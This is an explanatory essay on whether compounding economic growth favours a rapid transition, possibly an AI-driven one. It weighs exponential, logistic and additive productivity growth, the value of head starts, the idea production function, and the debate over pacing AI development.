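# Does compounding growth favour a rapid transition? Exponential growth, plateaus and the cost of delay

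## What is the disagreement about the speed of a transition?

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces, usually measured per person. Over the long run it comes mostly from new ideas and technologies. Writers on the far future often treat growth as a transition from today's economy to one near the limits of what technology allows, and many of them expect advanced AI to bring that transition about. They disagree about how much its speed matters.

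People who want a faster transition argue that growth compounds. Each gain enlarges the base for the next, so a small difference in pace, if sustained, eventually produces a very large difference in income. Their opponents appeal to a plateau, a level at which further progress becomes negligible. If technology has such a level, a slower society reaches it too, only later.

The arithmetic in both arguments is sound. The compounding argument is about the years of growth and the plateau argument is about the years after growth has stopped, so a person can accept both and still not know whether the transition should be rapid.

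### Rates and curves

A *growth rate* is the percentage by which something rises in a year: at 2%, an income of $50,000 becomes $51,000. The *doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double at a steady rate. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer estimates it by dividing 72 by the growth rate. Income per person in India grew by 1.8% a year between 1950 and 1975, which would double it every forty years. In China it grew by almost 6% a year between 1975 and 2000, which would double it every twelve. In the forty years it takes income to double at India's rate, it would double three times at China's, reaching eight times its starting level.

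*Linear* growth adds the same amount each year, like a salary that rises by $1,000 annually. Its percentage rate falls as the total rises, since $1,000 is 2% of $50,000 but only 1% of $100,000. *Exponential* growth adds the same percentage each year. A review of a book on growth from the Cato Institute compares it to interest on savings, because growth applies to the result of earlier growth. People judge this kind of growth badly. Romer illustrates it with a banker who asks for one penny on the first square of a chessboard and twice as much on each square after it. If only the white squares count, the last payment is $21.5 million. If all sixty-four count, it is $92 million billion. Starting with pounds instead of pennies matters much less than how often the sum doubles, and Romer thinks the same holds for nations.

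In *faster-than-exponential* growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. An economy that doubled in forty years, then in twenty, then in ten, and so on, would pass every finite size within eighty years, so no real economy could keep this up for the full eighty years.

An *S-curve* looks exponential at first, then slows and approaches a ceiling. The share of a country's homes with electricity tends to grow this way, reaching its *plateau* when nearly every home is connected. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, whose growth rate falls as it nears the ceiling. If y is the present level, K the ceiling and r the growth rate far below the ceiling, the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K). The curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential using early data. If a quantity starts at 1 and r is 3% a year, after twenty years it reaches 1.74 on a logistic curve with a ceiling of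 20 and 1.81 on an exponential, a gap of about 4%. The plateau for technology as a whole is called *technological maturity*, the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly all the important capabilities that physics permits.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two kinds of faster progress. A *head start* (Ord's word is "advancement") brings every later stage forward by a fixed time, so a society one year ahead today is still one year ahead in the year 3000. A *speed-up* permanently raises the pace, so the time gained keeps growing. Ord's example is a society that achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

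Repeated speed-ups can compound into exponential growth. Ord starts from a straight upward line and adds a 1% speed-up at regular intervals, each of which steepens the slope left by the last, until the line becomes an exponential curve. If each speed-up also hastened the next, growth would be even faster and the curve would approach a vertical line at a finite date. Ord also doubts that lasting speed-ups are easy to cause, because bringing forward a change that would have happened anyway gives only a head start. He thinks farming was probably such a change, since people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world.

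### Two paths to one ceiling

Suppose income per person grows at either 2% or 3% a year, and that growth stops dead when income reaches 20 times today's level.

| Years from now | Income at 2% (today = 1) | Income at 3% (today = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 75 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| 125 | 11.9 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 150 | 19.5 | 20 | 1.03 |
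| 175 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

In the table, a difference of one percentage point in annual growth leaves one society at 7.2 times today's income after a century and the other at 19.2 times, which seems to support the compounding argument. But the faster society reaches the income ceiling after about 101 years, and the slower one reaches it after about 151. From then on, their incomes are identical.

Until it reaches the ceiling, the 3% path is a speed-up relative to the 2% path. It doubles income twelve years sooner and reaches the ceiling fifty years sooner. The extra income over the whole period totals about 680 times what a person earns in a year today, or 34 years of income at the ceiling. This is a large gain, but the faster society receives it only once, and it is the same size whether the plateau lasts a thousand years or a million.

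The sudden stop is unrealistic, but the conclusion depends little on it. If growth instead follows logistic curves with the same rates and ceiling as before, the faster society reaches 95% of the ceiling after about 199 years and the slower one after about 297. Both arrive later, and the gap between their arrival times is wider, but they still converge.

Using income to measure how good things are is a more serious simplification, because twenty times the income need not make a life twenty times as good. Ord instead plots value, meaning whatever makes the world better or worse, and he is unsure that it has grown exponentially at all. It probably has on views that count each additional person as an additional good, because population has grown so much, but it probably hasn't on most other views.

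### What the answer depends on

Without the ceiling, the compounding argument is easily the stronger one. After 300 years, income would be about 7,100 times today's level on the 3% path and 380 times on the 2% path, and the ratio between them would keep growing. Romer thinks there is plenty of room for growth, and writes that every generation has underestimated how many ideas remain. He calculates that choosing four chemical elements and mixing them in simple proportions gives about 330 billion possible recipes, which would take nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. This shows that there is an enormous number of things to try, but a ceiling depends on how many of them are worth having, which the calculation doesn't measure.

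If there is a ceiling on income, the two paths would reach it after about 234 and 349 years if it is 1,000 times today's income, and after about 467 and 698 years if it is a million times. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the ceiling's height, so even a very high ceiling is only centuries away at ordinary growth rates. That is far enough away for a government with a fifty-year horizon to ignore, and the compounding argument is the right guide to its choices, but it is close for someone thinking about the next hundred thousand years.

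If forecasts of rapid AI-driven growth are right, a twentyfold rise in output could come sooner. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) collect predictions from people in and around the AI industry, who suggest annual growth of 10–15%, 30% and beyond, or even a doubling every year. At 30%, a twentyfold rise would take about eleven years. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and propose a baseline of 4–5%, because they expect AI to affect output with long and variable lags. At 5%, the same rise would take about sixty-one years, which is still within many people's lifetimes.

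The two paths are also based on the assumption that all parts of society advance at the same pace. Ord deliberately makes the same assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he imagines science, technology, culture and moral norms all moving ahead by a year. He notes that if only some of them advanced, the rest might hold them back. In that case the 3% path may not be possible, however quickly engineers work. An older worry, which Ord traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that technology advances without wisdom keeping up. A society could then reach the ceiling on time but lack the institutions it needs to be safe there.

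People who agree on the growth curves can still disagree about how much speed matters, depending on whose welfare they count. A thirty-year-old who lives to eighty-five will never see the plateau on either path. By the end of her life, income is about 5.1 times today's level at 3% growth and 3.0 times at 2%, so speed matters a great deal to her. It makes no difference to the income of people born two hundred or more years from now. They may far outnumber her contemporaries, since the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. The economist Tyler Cowen, one of the best-known advocates of growth, rejects discounting future well-being just because it is far off, much as Ord does (Cato Unbound, 2019), so impatience doesn't explain his position.

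All of this assumes that both societies reach the same ceiling. If the faster path carried an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of human extinction on arrival, that risk would outweigh the gain of 680 years' income if the plateau would otherwise have lasted longer than about 3,400 years. Conversely, if slow growth made a society more fragile, the faster path's slightly better chance of reaching the ceiling would be worth more than the fifty years it saved.

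Ord's version of the point is that the value of a head start depends on what brings humanity to an end. If the end comes at a date that progress doesn't affect, such as when the sun burns out, a one-year head start replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level. If progress itself brings the end nearer, for instance through a weapon more destructive and easier to obtain than nuclear bombs, the head start removes a year without replacing it. Ord does not say which case is more likely, but he complains that people who write about the value of progress rarely ask.

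### Where the debate comes from

The compounding argument belongs to growth economics and to progress studies, a movement of researchers and writers who ask what causes progress and how to get more of it. Cowen is a leading figure in both. His favourite comparison is that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended with Mexico's standard of living. The plateau argument belongs to longtermism, the view in moral philosophy that the very long future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 that if the world had suddenly made a century's worth of progress in 1800, later events would have happened a hundred years earlier, but the long run would otherwise have been much the same.

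For most of its history, this disagreement was about research budgets and charitable priorities, but in 2026 it turned to AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI models so that safety work and public deliberation could keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, accepts that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

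Some of the opposition to a slowdown is about who is ahead. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes smaller firms that expect a freeze to lock in the leaders' advantage, and President Trump, who wrote that only China is happy about a slowdown. These objections have little to do with compounding or plateaus, since they would be just as strong whether growth continued forever or stopped next century.

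Even people who favour slowing the transition disagree about how much slowing is enough. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make them very small. He rejected an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Both views imply that the speed of the transition affects where it ends, whereas the comparison of two paths to a common ceiling assumes that it does not.

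## How much is a head start worth while growth compounds?

Most policies help some people and hurt others, and moral philosophers have no agreed way to weigh the two. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay on his book *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen starts with an easy comparison. He thinks life is better for nearly everyone in a much wealthier society, such as Denmark compared with Burkina Faso, or Denmark now compared with Denmark in 1930. If so, a society has good reason to choose whatever makes it that much wealthier, even if some people lose along the way.

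Compounding growth can make a poor country rich. In the early 1960s South Korea was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa. If a country raises its growth rate by two percentage points, its income after 55.5 years is three times what it would otherwise have been. Cowen thinks many emerging economies could raise their growth rates by that much. He doesn't discount distant well-being, so he counts these later gains almost in full. But he argues that growth must be sustainable and that no amount of it justifies violating absolute human rights. His idea of wealth also includes leisure and the environment as well as GDP.

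The philosopher Agnes Callard, replying to Cowen, compares helping the distant future to buying a gift for a teenager you last saw when they were a toddler, only much harder. Cowen answers that we can invest in good institutions, which should help in many possible futures even if nobody can foresee the details. He worries more that progress reverts to the mean, in which case a gain made today would wear off instead of bringing lasting benefits.

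### Eighteen days of progress

Cowen's examples are speed-ups lasting decades. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), Clancy estimates the dollar value of a much smaller one. He supposes that US income per person grows by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, then returns to 2% growth. That is 5% more progress than usual in that year, so the country stays permanently about eighteen days ahead of where it would have been.

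Income per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1% is worth $90 a year to each American. The average American is about forty and has twenty-five working years left, so the gain across 340 million people comes to $765 billion. Clancy then adds the value of better health. American life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years a year, and 5% more progress would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. He values a year of life at $282,000, the bottom of the US health department's range, which makes the extra days worth $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion.

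This calculation ignores population change, discounting and people not yet born, and it holds the $90 constant, although 0.1% of a growing income would also grow. Clancy's fuller model accounts for all of this and also gives $1.2 trillion. *What is progress worth?* explains that the model finds the cash payments that would leave people as well off as the extra progress would, and then the sum one would have to invest today to fund them. The health figure is the least certain part. If a year of life is valued at $1.5 million, the top of the department's range, the extra days alone would be worth about $2.6 trillion.

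Clancy has a reason to want a large number, because he works for the Abundance and Growth Fund, a philanthropic fund with $120 million to spend on faster progress (*28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*). But the number is large mainly because the United States has a lot of people, and it comes to about $3,700 per person.

The AI policy researcher Krier (2026) cites the estimate as a reason to be wary of pausing AI, because of the value lost, the poverty that would persist and the deaths from delayed medical advances. By Clancy's simple arithmetic, a year without any progress would cost Americans about $25 trillion, which is twenty times as much as the eighteen days and roughly 80% of a year's output. A pause in AI would stop only part of a year's progress, so it should cost less than this unless AI was about to make progress much faster. Clancy's calculation also leaves out risk, since he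 was estimating the value of ordinary progress.

### Why expect growth to compound?

Clancy assumes that growth continues at 2%. Jason Crawford defends a stronger version in The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline*, arguing that people should expect at least exponential growth and treat anything slower as needing an explanation. His historical examples include the number of transistors on a chip and energy use per person. Energy use per person grew exponentially for a couple of centuries, but that growth stopped around 1970, so the example also counts against his view.

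Crawford's theoretical argument is about reinvestment. Suppose an economy puts 10% of its resources into growth each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested. It then grows by 3% a year for as long as both numbers hold. Crawford accepts that discoveries get harder, since doctors could save lives in the 1860s by washing their hands, but now they have to sequence genomes. He thinks a growing economy can pay for the extra effort, because its research budget grows even if it spends a constant share of its output on research. But research also needs people, and he is deeply worried by forecasts that the world's population will level off at around eleven billion by 2100.

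Whether the return on research really holds steady depends on how much existing knowledge helps people discover more. Economists represent this with an idea production function. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, uses one that, leaving out a constant multiplier, is

dA/dt = L · A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, L is research effort (for instance, the number of researchers) and dA/dt is the new knowledge they produce each year. The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders discovery. If φ is zero, a researcher finds the same amount each year however much is already known. If φ is positive, past discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. If φ is negative, each new discovery takes more work because the easy ones have gone.

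Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, L · A^(φ−1). When φ is 1, A drops out, so a fixed number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate forever. With the same number of researchers, the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates if φ is below 1, and rises if φ is above 1. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. The examples here use the simplest assumption, that income per person rises in proportion to A.

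Suppose two economies have the same constant research effort, L = 0.02, but one starts with twice as much knowledge as the other. The laggard starts at 1 and the leader at 2. Twenty years later they have reached these levels:

| φ | Laggard | Leader | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.34 | 2.19 | 0.85 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 2.61 | 1.17 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 2.98 | 1.49 | 2.00 |
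| 2 | 1.67 | 10.00 | 8.33 | 6.00 |

At φ = 1, the leader stays twice the laggard's size. At φ = 0, both economies add 0.02 a year, so the gap stays at 1 while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33 over a century. At φ = 2, the ratio grows. The leader would reach infinity after 25 years and the laggard after 50, so the equation must stop being a good description before then.

The leader's head start in years is constant in every row. With L fixed, both economies follow the same path, with the laggard about 35 years behind if φ = 1 and 50 if φ = 0. The value of φ determines how much the economies grow in those years, and so how large the head start looks at any given date.

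### When research effort grows

In reality the number of researchers has grown, so if φ were 1, the growth rate would have risen enormously. Crawford cites a calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander that if American growth had risen in line with researcher numbers since 1930, it would now be 50% a year and the average income would be $50 million. Most estimates of φ are below 1, and some are far below.

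Jones shows that when φ is below 1 and research effort grows at a rate n, the growth rate of knowledge settles at n/(1 − φ). If research effort grows by 1% a year, knowledge grows by 1% a year when φ is 0 and by 2% when φ is 0.5. Suppose a one-off addition to knowledge puts one such economy 10% ahead of where it would have been. If φ is 0, the absolute lead stays constant while the stock of knowledge doubles every seventy years, so the proportional lead falls to 5% after seventy years and 2.5% after 140. For any φ below 1, a small proportional lead shrinks at about the rate n.

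The gift is worth nine and a half years at first, less than five after seventy years and about six months after three hundred. It is therefore not a true head start, which would stay the same length. Cowen's worry that gains wear off has some basis in this model, though the lead fades here, not the level of income.

The gain fades slowly, though, relative to a working life. If Clancy's extra 0.1% faded by 1% a year, the income part of his estimate would fall from $765 billion to about $680 billion. If research effort grew by 3% a year and the gain faded that much faster, the income part would still be about $540 billion. People who disagree about φ can therefore agree that a little extra progress is worth a great deal to Americans alive today.

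In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) considers an economy that permanently raises the share of its people who do research. Growth speeds up, then drifts back to its long-run rate. If the long-run rate is 1% and the change lifts growth to 2%, half of the extra growth is gone after 203 years when φ is 0.8, after 41 years when φ is 0 and after 14 years when φ is −2. Income stays higher than it would have been, by a roughly constant percentage, for as long as the larger research share lasts. Economists call this a level effect. The income gap doesn't keep widening as it does in Cowen's comparisons of growth rates.

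Level effects can still be large for a very long time. American income per person has grown by 2% a year since the 1950s, but Jones attributes only 0.3 points of that to population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in his model. The rest came from more education, more people in work, more research and a better allocation of talent and capital. In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky highlights the alarming implication that growth falls to 0.3% a year once these other sources run out. At that rate, income takes about 230 years to double. Jones also describes ways to postpone this, such as bringing many more women, and many more people in China and India, into research.

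Crawford's reinvestment argument looks stronger in this light. If research effort rises in proportion to output, and output in proportion to knowledge, L in the equation becomes a multiple of A. New knowledge then depends on A^(1+φ), and steady exponential growth needs only φ = 0. But an economy can't simply buy more researchers with its higher output, because richer people have not been having more children. AI that could do research would remove that limit, which is why growth accelerates in some models with advanced AI.

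### When does a lead over a rival last?

Governments and companies often use "head start" to mean being ahead of someone else. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world, and presents the Trump administration's policies as groundwork for American dominance in AI. Such a lead may be worth a great deal to whoever holds it, even if it doesn't bring the world's progress forward.

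The United States produces about eight times as much as Britain, and always will if both grow exponentially at the same rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks what would happen if growth became faster than exponential after AGI (AI that can do the work people do) arrives. More output would buy more artificial labour, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster. Forethought's equation has the same form as the φ = 2 row in the table. If nothing intervened, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

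But countries trade, so the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded together without it, they would outgrow it. A would-be leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Forethought considers this plausible for the United States if it leads on AI, and notes that America and its allies already have more than half. Cutting off trade would damage the leader's own economy, since no country can make advanced chips alone. In Forethought's illustration, output everywhere temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. A country whose economy doubled every year would soon make up the loss, so the loss might not deter it.

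Imitation is a bigger obstacle to keeping a lead, because rivals can copy the leader's discoveries. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and Forethought thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1 was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. Commerce also spreads knowledge. American AI companies would profit from instructing workers in German factories to build better robots, which would leave the robots in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales.

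The historical evidence mostly favours the imitators. According to Conversable Economist's *Industrial Policy Lessons from South Korea*, Japan's income per person was triple South Korea's in 1990 but only 7% higher by 2021. Income per person therefore grew, on average, more than three percentage points a year faster in South Korea than in Japan over those three decades. Jones warns for a similar reason against applying the idea production function to single countries. Luxembourg and Singapore also use ideas from researchers elsewhere, so the stock of ideas (A) that matters to their growth is largely the world's.

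When φ = 1, the leader's proportional advantage lasts forever without copying. If the laggard also copies 5% of the difference between its knowledge and the leader's each year, that advantage halves about every fourteen years. At φ = 2, the same copying narrows the ratio between them for about thirteen years, after which the leader's acceleration outweighs the copying and the ratio widens again. So a lead over a rival grows only if the leader's faster growth outweighs what the rival gains from copying. Faster-than-exponential growth makes that possible but does not guarantee it.

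A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes how long copying would remain possible. The commenter thinks that once AIs do the research, hardly any humans will know anything worth leaking, and that a head start of years, or perhaps months, would let even a small nation outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. Rivals would then learn little from spies or employees, but they could still buy the products and take them apart. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to prevent copying. It thinks the most likely such effort is a coalition of the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips.

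A company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start much smaller. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its rivals caught up in nine months, its capital would have to double every month to overtake theirs. Forethought calls this plausible but unlikely.

Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. A country that briefly had 90% of world output might use its advantage to claim 90% of the solar system's resources, and it would keep them after technology had levelled off and its rivals had caught up to the same level.

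### What is the extra income worth?

In another reply to Cowen, the sociologist Joshua Kim accepts the arithmetic of compounding but asks why he should favour policies that make his grandchildren even richer when they will be much richer than he is anyway. He would rather redistribute some of today's wealth.

Economists would put Kim's point in terms of diminishing returns, meaning that an extra $1,000 matters more to someone living on $10,000 a year than to someone living on $100,000. A utility function converts consumption, or roughly income, into well-being, and the most common simple choice is the logarithm. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same 0.69 units of well-being, whether from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. The extra $1,000 is then worth nearly ten times as much to the poorer person. Open Philanthropy uses logarithmic utility to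 value the income that research produces.

If income grows by 2% a year, its logarithm rises by about 0.02 a year, so exponential growth in income gives only linear growth in well-being. After a century, well-being has risen by 2.96 units on the 3% path and by 1.98 on the 2% path, a much smaller difference than in income. A one-year head start on the 2% path keeps well-being 0.02 units higher in every later year, however rich people become, so the benefit doesn't compound.

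Other utility functions flatten faster than the logarithm. The standard family, which Jones also uses, is (c^(1−ζ) − 1)/(1 − ζ), where c is consumption and ζ (zeta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As ζ approaches 1, the formula becomes the logarithm. With ζ at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, it becomes 1 − 1/c, so growth can never add more than 1 unit of well-being. Doubling consumption adds 0.5 units, half of that maximum, while a tenfold rise adds 0.9 and a hundredfold rise adds 0.99.

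Well-being then reaches a plateau even if technology keeps improving. If growth continues at 2% forever, the total value of a one-year head start is finite, about the difference between a year of well-being at the ceiling and a year at today's level. People receive roughly 86% of that value in the first century.

Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* raises this objection to Cowen. Its author suspects that once people have the basic necessities, doubling their income might raise their well-being by only 1% or 2%. If so, the society that grew at 3% for a century would be only about 1.4% to 2.8% better off than the one that grew at 2%. The author also complains that Cowen sometimes moves from not discounting future well-being to not discounting future consumption. These are different, because a dollar does less for a person who is seven times richer, whatever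 the date. Cowen does accept discounting for financial flows, and he concedes that a utilitarian, who counts only well-being, has modest reasons to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level. He thinks the strong case for growth comes from also valuing other things, such as creativity and discovery. That may be right, but then those things need to compound, and income growth is only indirect evidence that they do.

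A better reply from advocates of growth is that utility functions leave out new products. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society that consumes only horses. Its economists would find that well-being levels off as people get more horses, and they might conclude that growth has little left to offer, because they would have no data on goods that didn't exist yet. Trammell argues that models without new products understate the benefits of growth, in a paper whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduces in *Growth models and new goods* (2023). Someone who has enough of every existing good can still gain from new ones, as a rich person in 1850 would have gained from antibiotics or a telephone.

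New goods could remove the ceiling on well-being without returning it to exponential growth. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) models an economy in which a constant number of new goods appears each period and measured GDP can still grow at a steady percentage rate. If each new good adds about as much to people's lives as the last, well-being rises in a straight line while measured GDP grows exponentially.

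An extra healthy year gives someone another year of everything they enjoy, so it doesn't lose value the way a second car does. It should also become more valuable relative to extra consumption as people get richer. But the gain in Clancy's calculation is also additive, at 0.1 years of life expectancy annually.

Population growth is the only way around the diminishing value of income that could let well-being compound fully. If each additional person adds as much well-being as the last, total well-being doubles whenever the population does, no matter how quickly extra income loses value for each person. This argument depends on the contested view that creating more happy people makes the world better. It also depends on faster economic growth leading to a larger population, but so far wealth and education seem to have led families to have fewer children.

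## Has productivity grown exponentially or in a straight line?

Productivity growth may compound, or it may be additive, with a gain of about the same size every year. Economists have mostly assumed compounding since the 1950s, when Robert Solow built it into the standard model of growth, and estimates of the value of faster progress usually start from the same assumption.

The natural place to test it is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour don't explain. Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists write output as

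Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is hours worked, α is usually about 0.3 and A is TFP. They have figures for output, capital and hours, so they can solve for A. If capital grows by 3% in a year and hours by 1%, output should grow by 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1%, or 1.6%. If it actually grows by 3%, TFP accounts for the other 1.4%. That remainder includes new technology, but also better management, a better-educated workforce (unless the economist adjusts hours for education) and any mistakes in the other figures.

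TFP matters for the speed of a transition because capital can't sustain growth alone. Each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, so income per worker would level off if TFP stopped rising.

### The case for a straight line

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) fits an exponential curve and a straight line to US TFP from 1947 to 1983, then uses each to forecast TFP up to 2019. Both fit the earlier data about equally well, but the exponential forecast turns out much too high, while the straight line stays close to what happened. TFP rose each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level, and that increment hardly changed in seventy years. On this straight-line view, productivity growth did not slow after the early 1970s, though economists have spent decades trying to explain a slowdown.

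Telling the two patterns apart takes a long time. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 1.22 after ten years if it grows exponentially at 2% a year, and 1.20 if it grows in a straight line by 0.02 a year. Ordinary noise in the data could hide that gap. After forty years the figures are 2.2 and 1.8.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) formalises the thought experiment by comparing two models. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Charles Jones of the idea production function.) In the additive model, this year's TFP is last year's plus a step b, while in the exponential model it is last year's multiplied by 1 + g. Both models include noise, and both b and g can drift a little every year, so the exponential model's growth rate can fall as evidence of a slowdown comes in.

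The test used US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out the war years 1942–1946. At each date, each model estimated the current trend from earlier data only and forecast total factor productivity (TFP) ten years ahead. The models were scored by how much probability they had given to the level TFP actually reached. The exponential model started with a 90% probability of being the better one. The additive model's probability stayed near its starting 10% until about the 1970s, then climbed, and has been close to 100% ever since, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The typical ten-year error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one, on a scale where US TFP was 1 in 1890 and is now around 8.

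Solow had good reason to assume that productivity grew exponentially. Jones and colleagues ran the same comparison on the years he studied, 1909 to 1949, and found little evidence favouring either exponential or straight-line growth.

Jones and colleagues also tested 23 countries, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30–60% larger than the additive model's. The additive model did better in all but one country. They name Ireland as the exception, but their table of errors shows Greece, perhaps because two labels were swapped. Taiwan and South Korea, known for their rapid growth, also followed roughly straight lines. China's record was ambiguous, because its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then grew rapidly.

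Professional forecasters also seem to have stopped assuming that productivity growth compounds. Jones and colleagues took ten-year productivity forecasts from a long-running American survey of economists and converted them to TFP, and the additive model explained them far better. Where the two disagreed, the additive model usually came closer to what happened, especially between 2010 and 2020.

In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Jones and colleagues describe US TFP growth as "conditionally additive" and say only that the international series are consistent with this. Their February claim was broader, covering growth across countries and time periods.

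### A straight line is not a plateau

Suppose TFP was 1 in 1947 and has risen by 0.025 every year since. The percentage growth rate halves by the time TFP has doubled. Output per hour rises faster than TFP, since better technology also makes it worthwhile to give each worker more capital. In the long run it is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), which with α at 0.3 gives these figures:

| Year | TFP (1947 = 1) | TFP growth | Output per hour (1947 = 1) | Growth in output per hour |
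|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.7 | 1.8% |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.7 | 1.4% |
| 2027 | 3.0 | 0.8% | 4.8 | 1.2% |
| 2067 | 4.0 | 0.6% | 7.2 | 0.9% |

Output per hour rises by 1.7 in the first forty years, 2.1 in the next forty and 2.4 in the forty after that, so its path curves upward even though its growth rate keeps falling. Philippon stresses that his model doesn't predict stagnation, because the yearly gains in living standards get larger without limit even as the growth rate approaches zero.

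If TFP keeps rising by a constant step, output per hour will take about 850 years to rise twentyfold and about 15,000 to rise a thousandfold, compared with 151 and 349 years at a steady 2%. A gain made today would no longer multiply, which undercuts the compounding argument. The plateau argument also becomes much less reassuring, because a society that took permanently smaller steps would stay behind a faster one for a very long time before any ceiling let it catch up.

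Philippon illustrates the first point with electricity. Suppose American factories had been electrified two decades sooner, so that the productivity boom of the 1930s had happened in the 1910s. If growth is exponential, TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour about twice as high, making Americans some $20 trillion a year richer. Philippon finds this implausible. In his model, TFP would be 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. That is still a lot for a twenty-year change made a century ago. The TFP gain equals about fourteen years of growth at the current step.

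### Steps that got bigger

Both models badly underestimated TFP in the 1950s, because the amount added to US TFP each year more than tripled around 1930. Philippon attributes the jump to electric power and the internal combustion engine, which inventors had developed decades earlier but factories and households adopted widely only then. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies because they improve many other things.

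To look further back, Philippon uses income per person in Britain as a stand-in for TFP, on assumptions he calls heroic. Income hardly grew before the 1600s, and he finds breaks around 1650 and 1830. As a share of TFP at the start of each period, the yearly increase was about 0.35% from 1650, 0.8% from 1830 and 3.3% from 1930. The percentage growth rate gradually fell within each period as TFP rose, then jumped to a new high at the next break.

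The long record looks much more like compounding than the postwar record does. Philippon suggests a hybrid model in which growth is additive in most years, but each year has a 0.5–1% chance of a break that resets the annual step in proportion to the level TFP has reached. Growth in this model therefore compounds, but over centuries instead of decades.

Jason Crawford, who argued that exponential growth should be the baseline, finds the twentieth-century evidence for straight lines compelling. But he points out that the best available estimates suggest growth over the very long run has been faster than exponential. If growth follows straight lines with breaks, the breaks should be getting larger and closer together, and a constant yearly chance of a break doesn't produce that pattern. He also wonders why computers left no visible break, and whether the next general-purpose technology is late.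 He thinks nobody has a model that explains both the acceleration over millennia and the slowdown in recent decades.

The first two breaks were about 180 years apart and the third came a century later, but three breaks are too few to tell whether this is the start of a pattern. The breaks still matter more to the case for a rapid transition than the linear growth between them, because people who expect advanced AI to transform growth are in effect predicting a fourth. Philippon himself writes that exponential growth in services seems "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution".

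### How strong is the statistical evidence?

A straight line with one break has four adjustable numbers, while a plain exponential has two, so the broken line can fit data well even if an exponential process produced them. This is a good objection to the breaks Philippon located with hindsight, but a weaker one to the 2026 comparison, where both models could drift and forecasts used only earlier data. Jones and colleagues also ran a version that allowed the exponential model two breaks and the additive model only one, and the additive model still did better.

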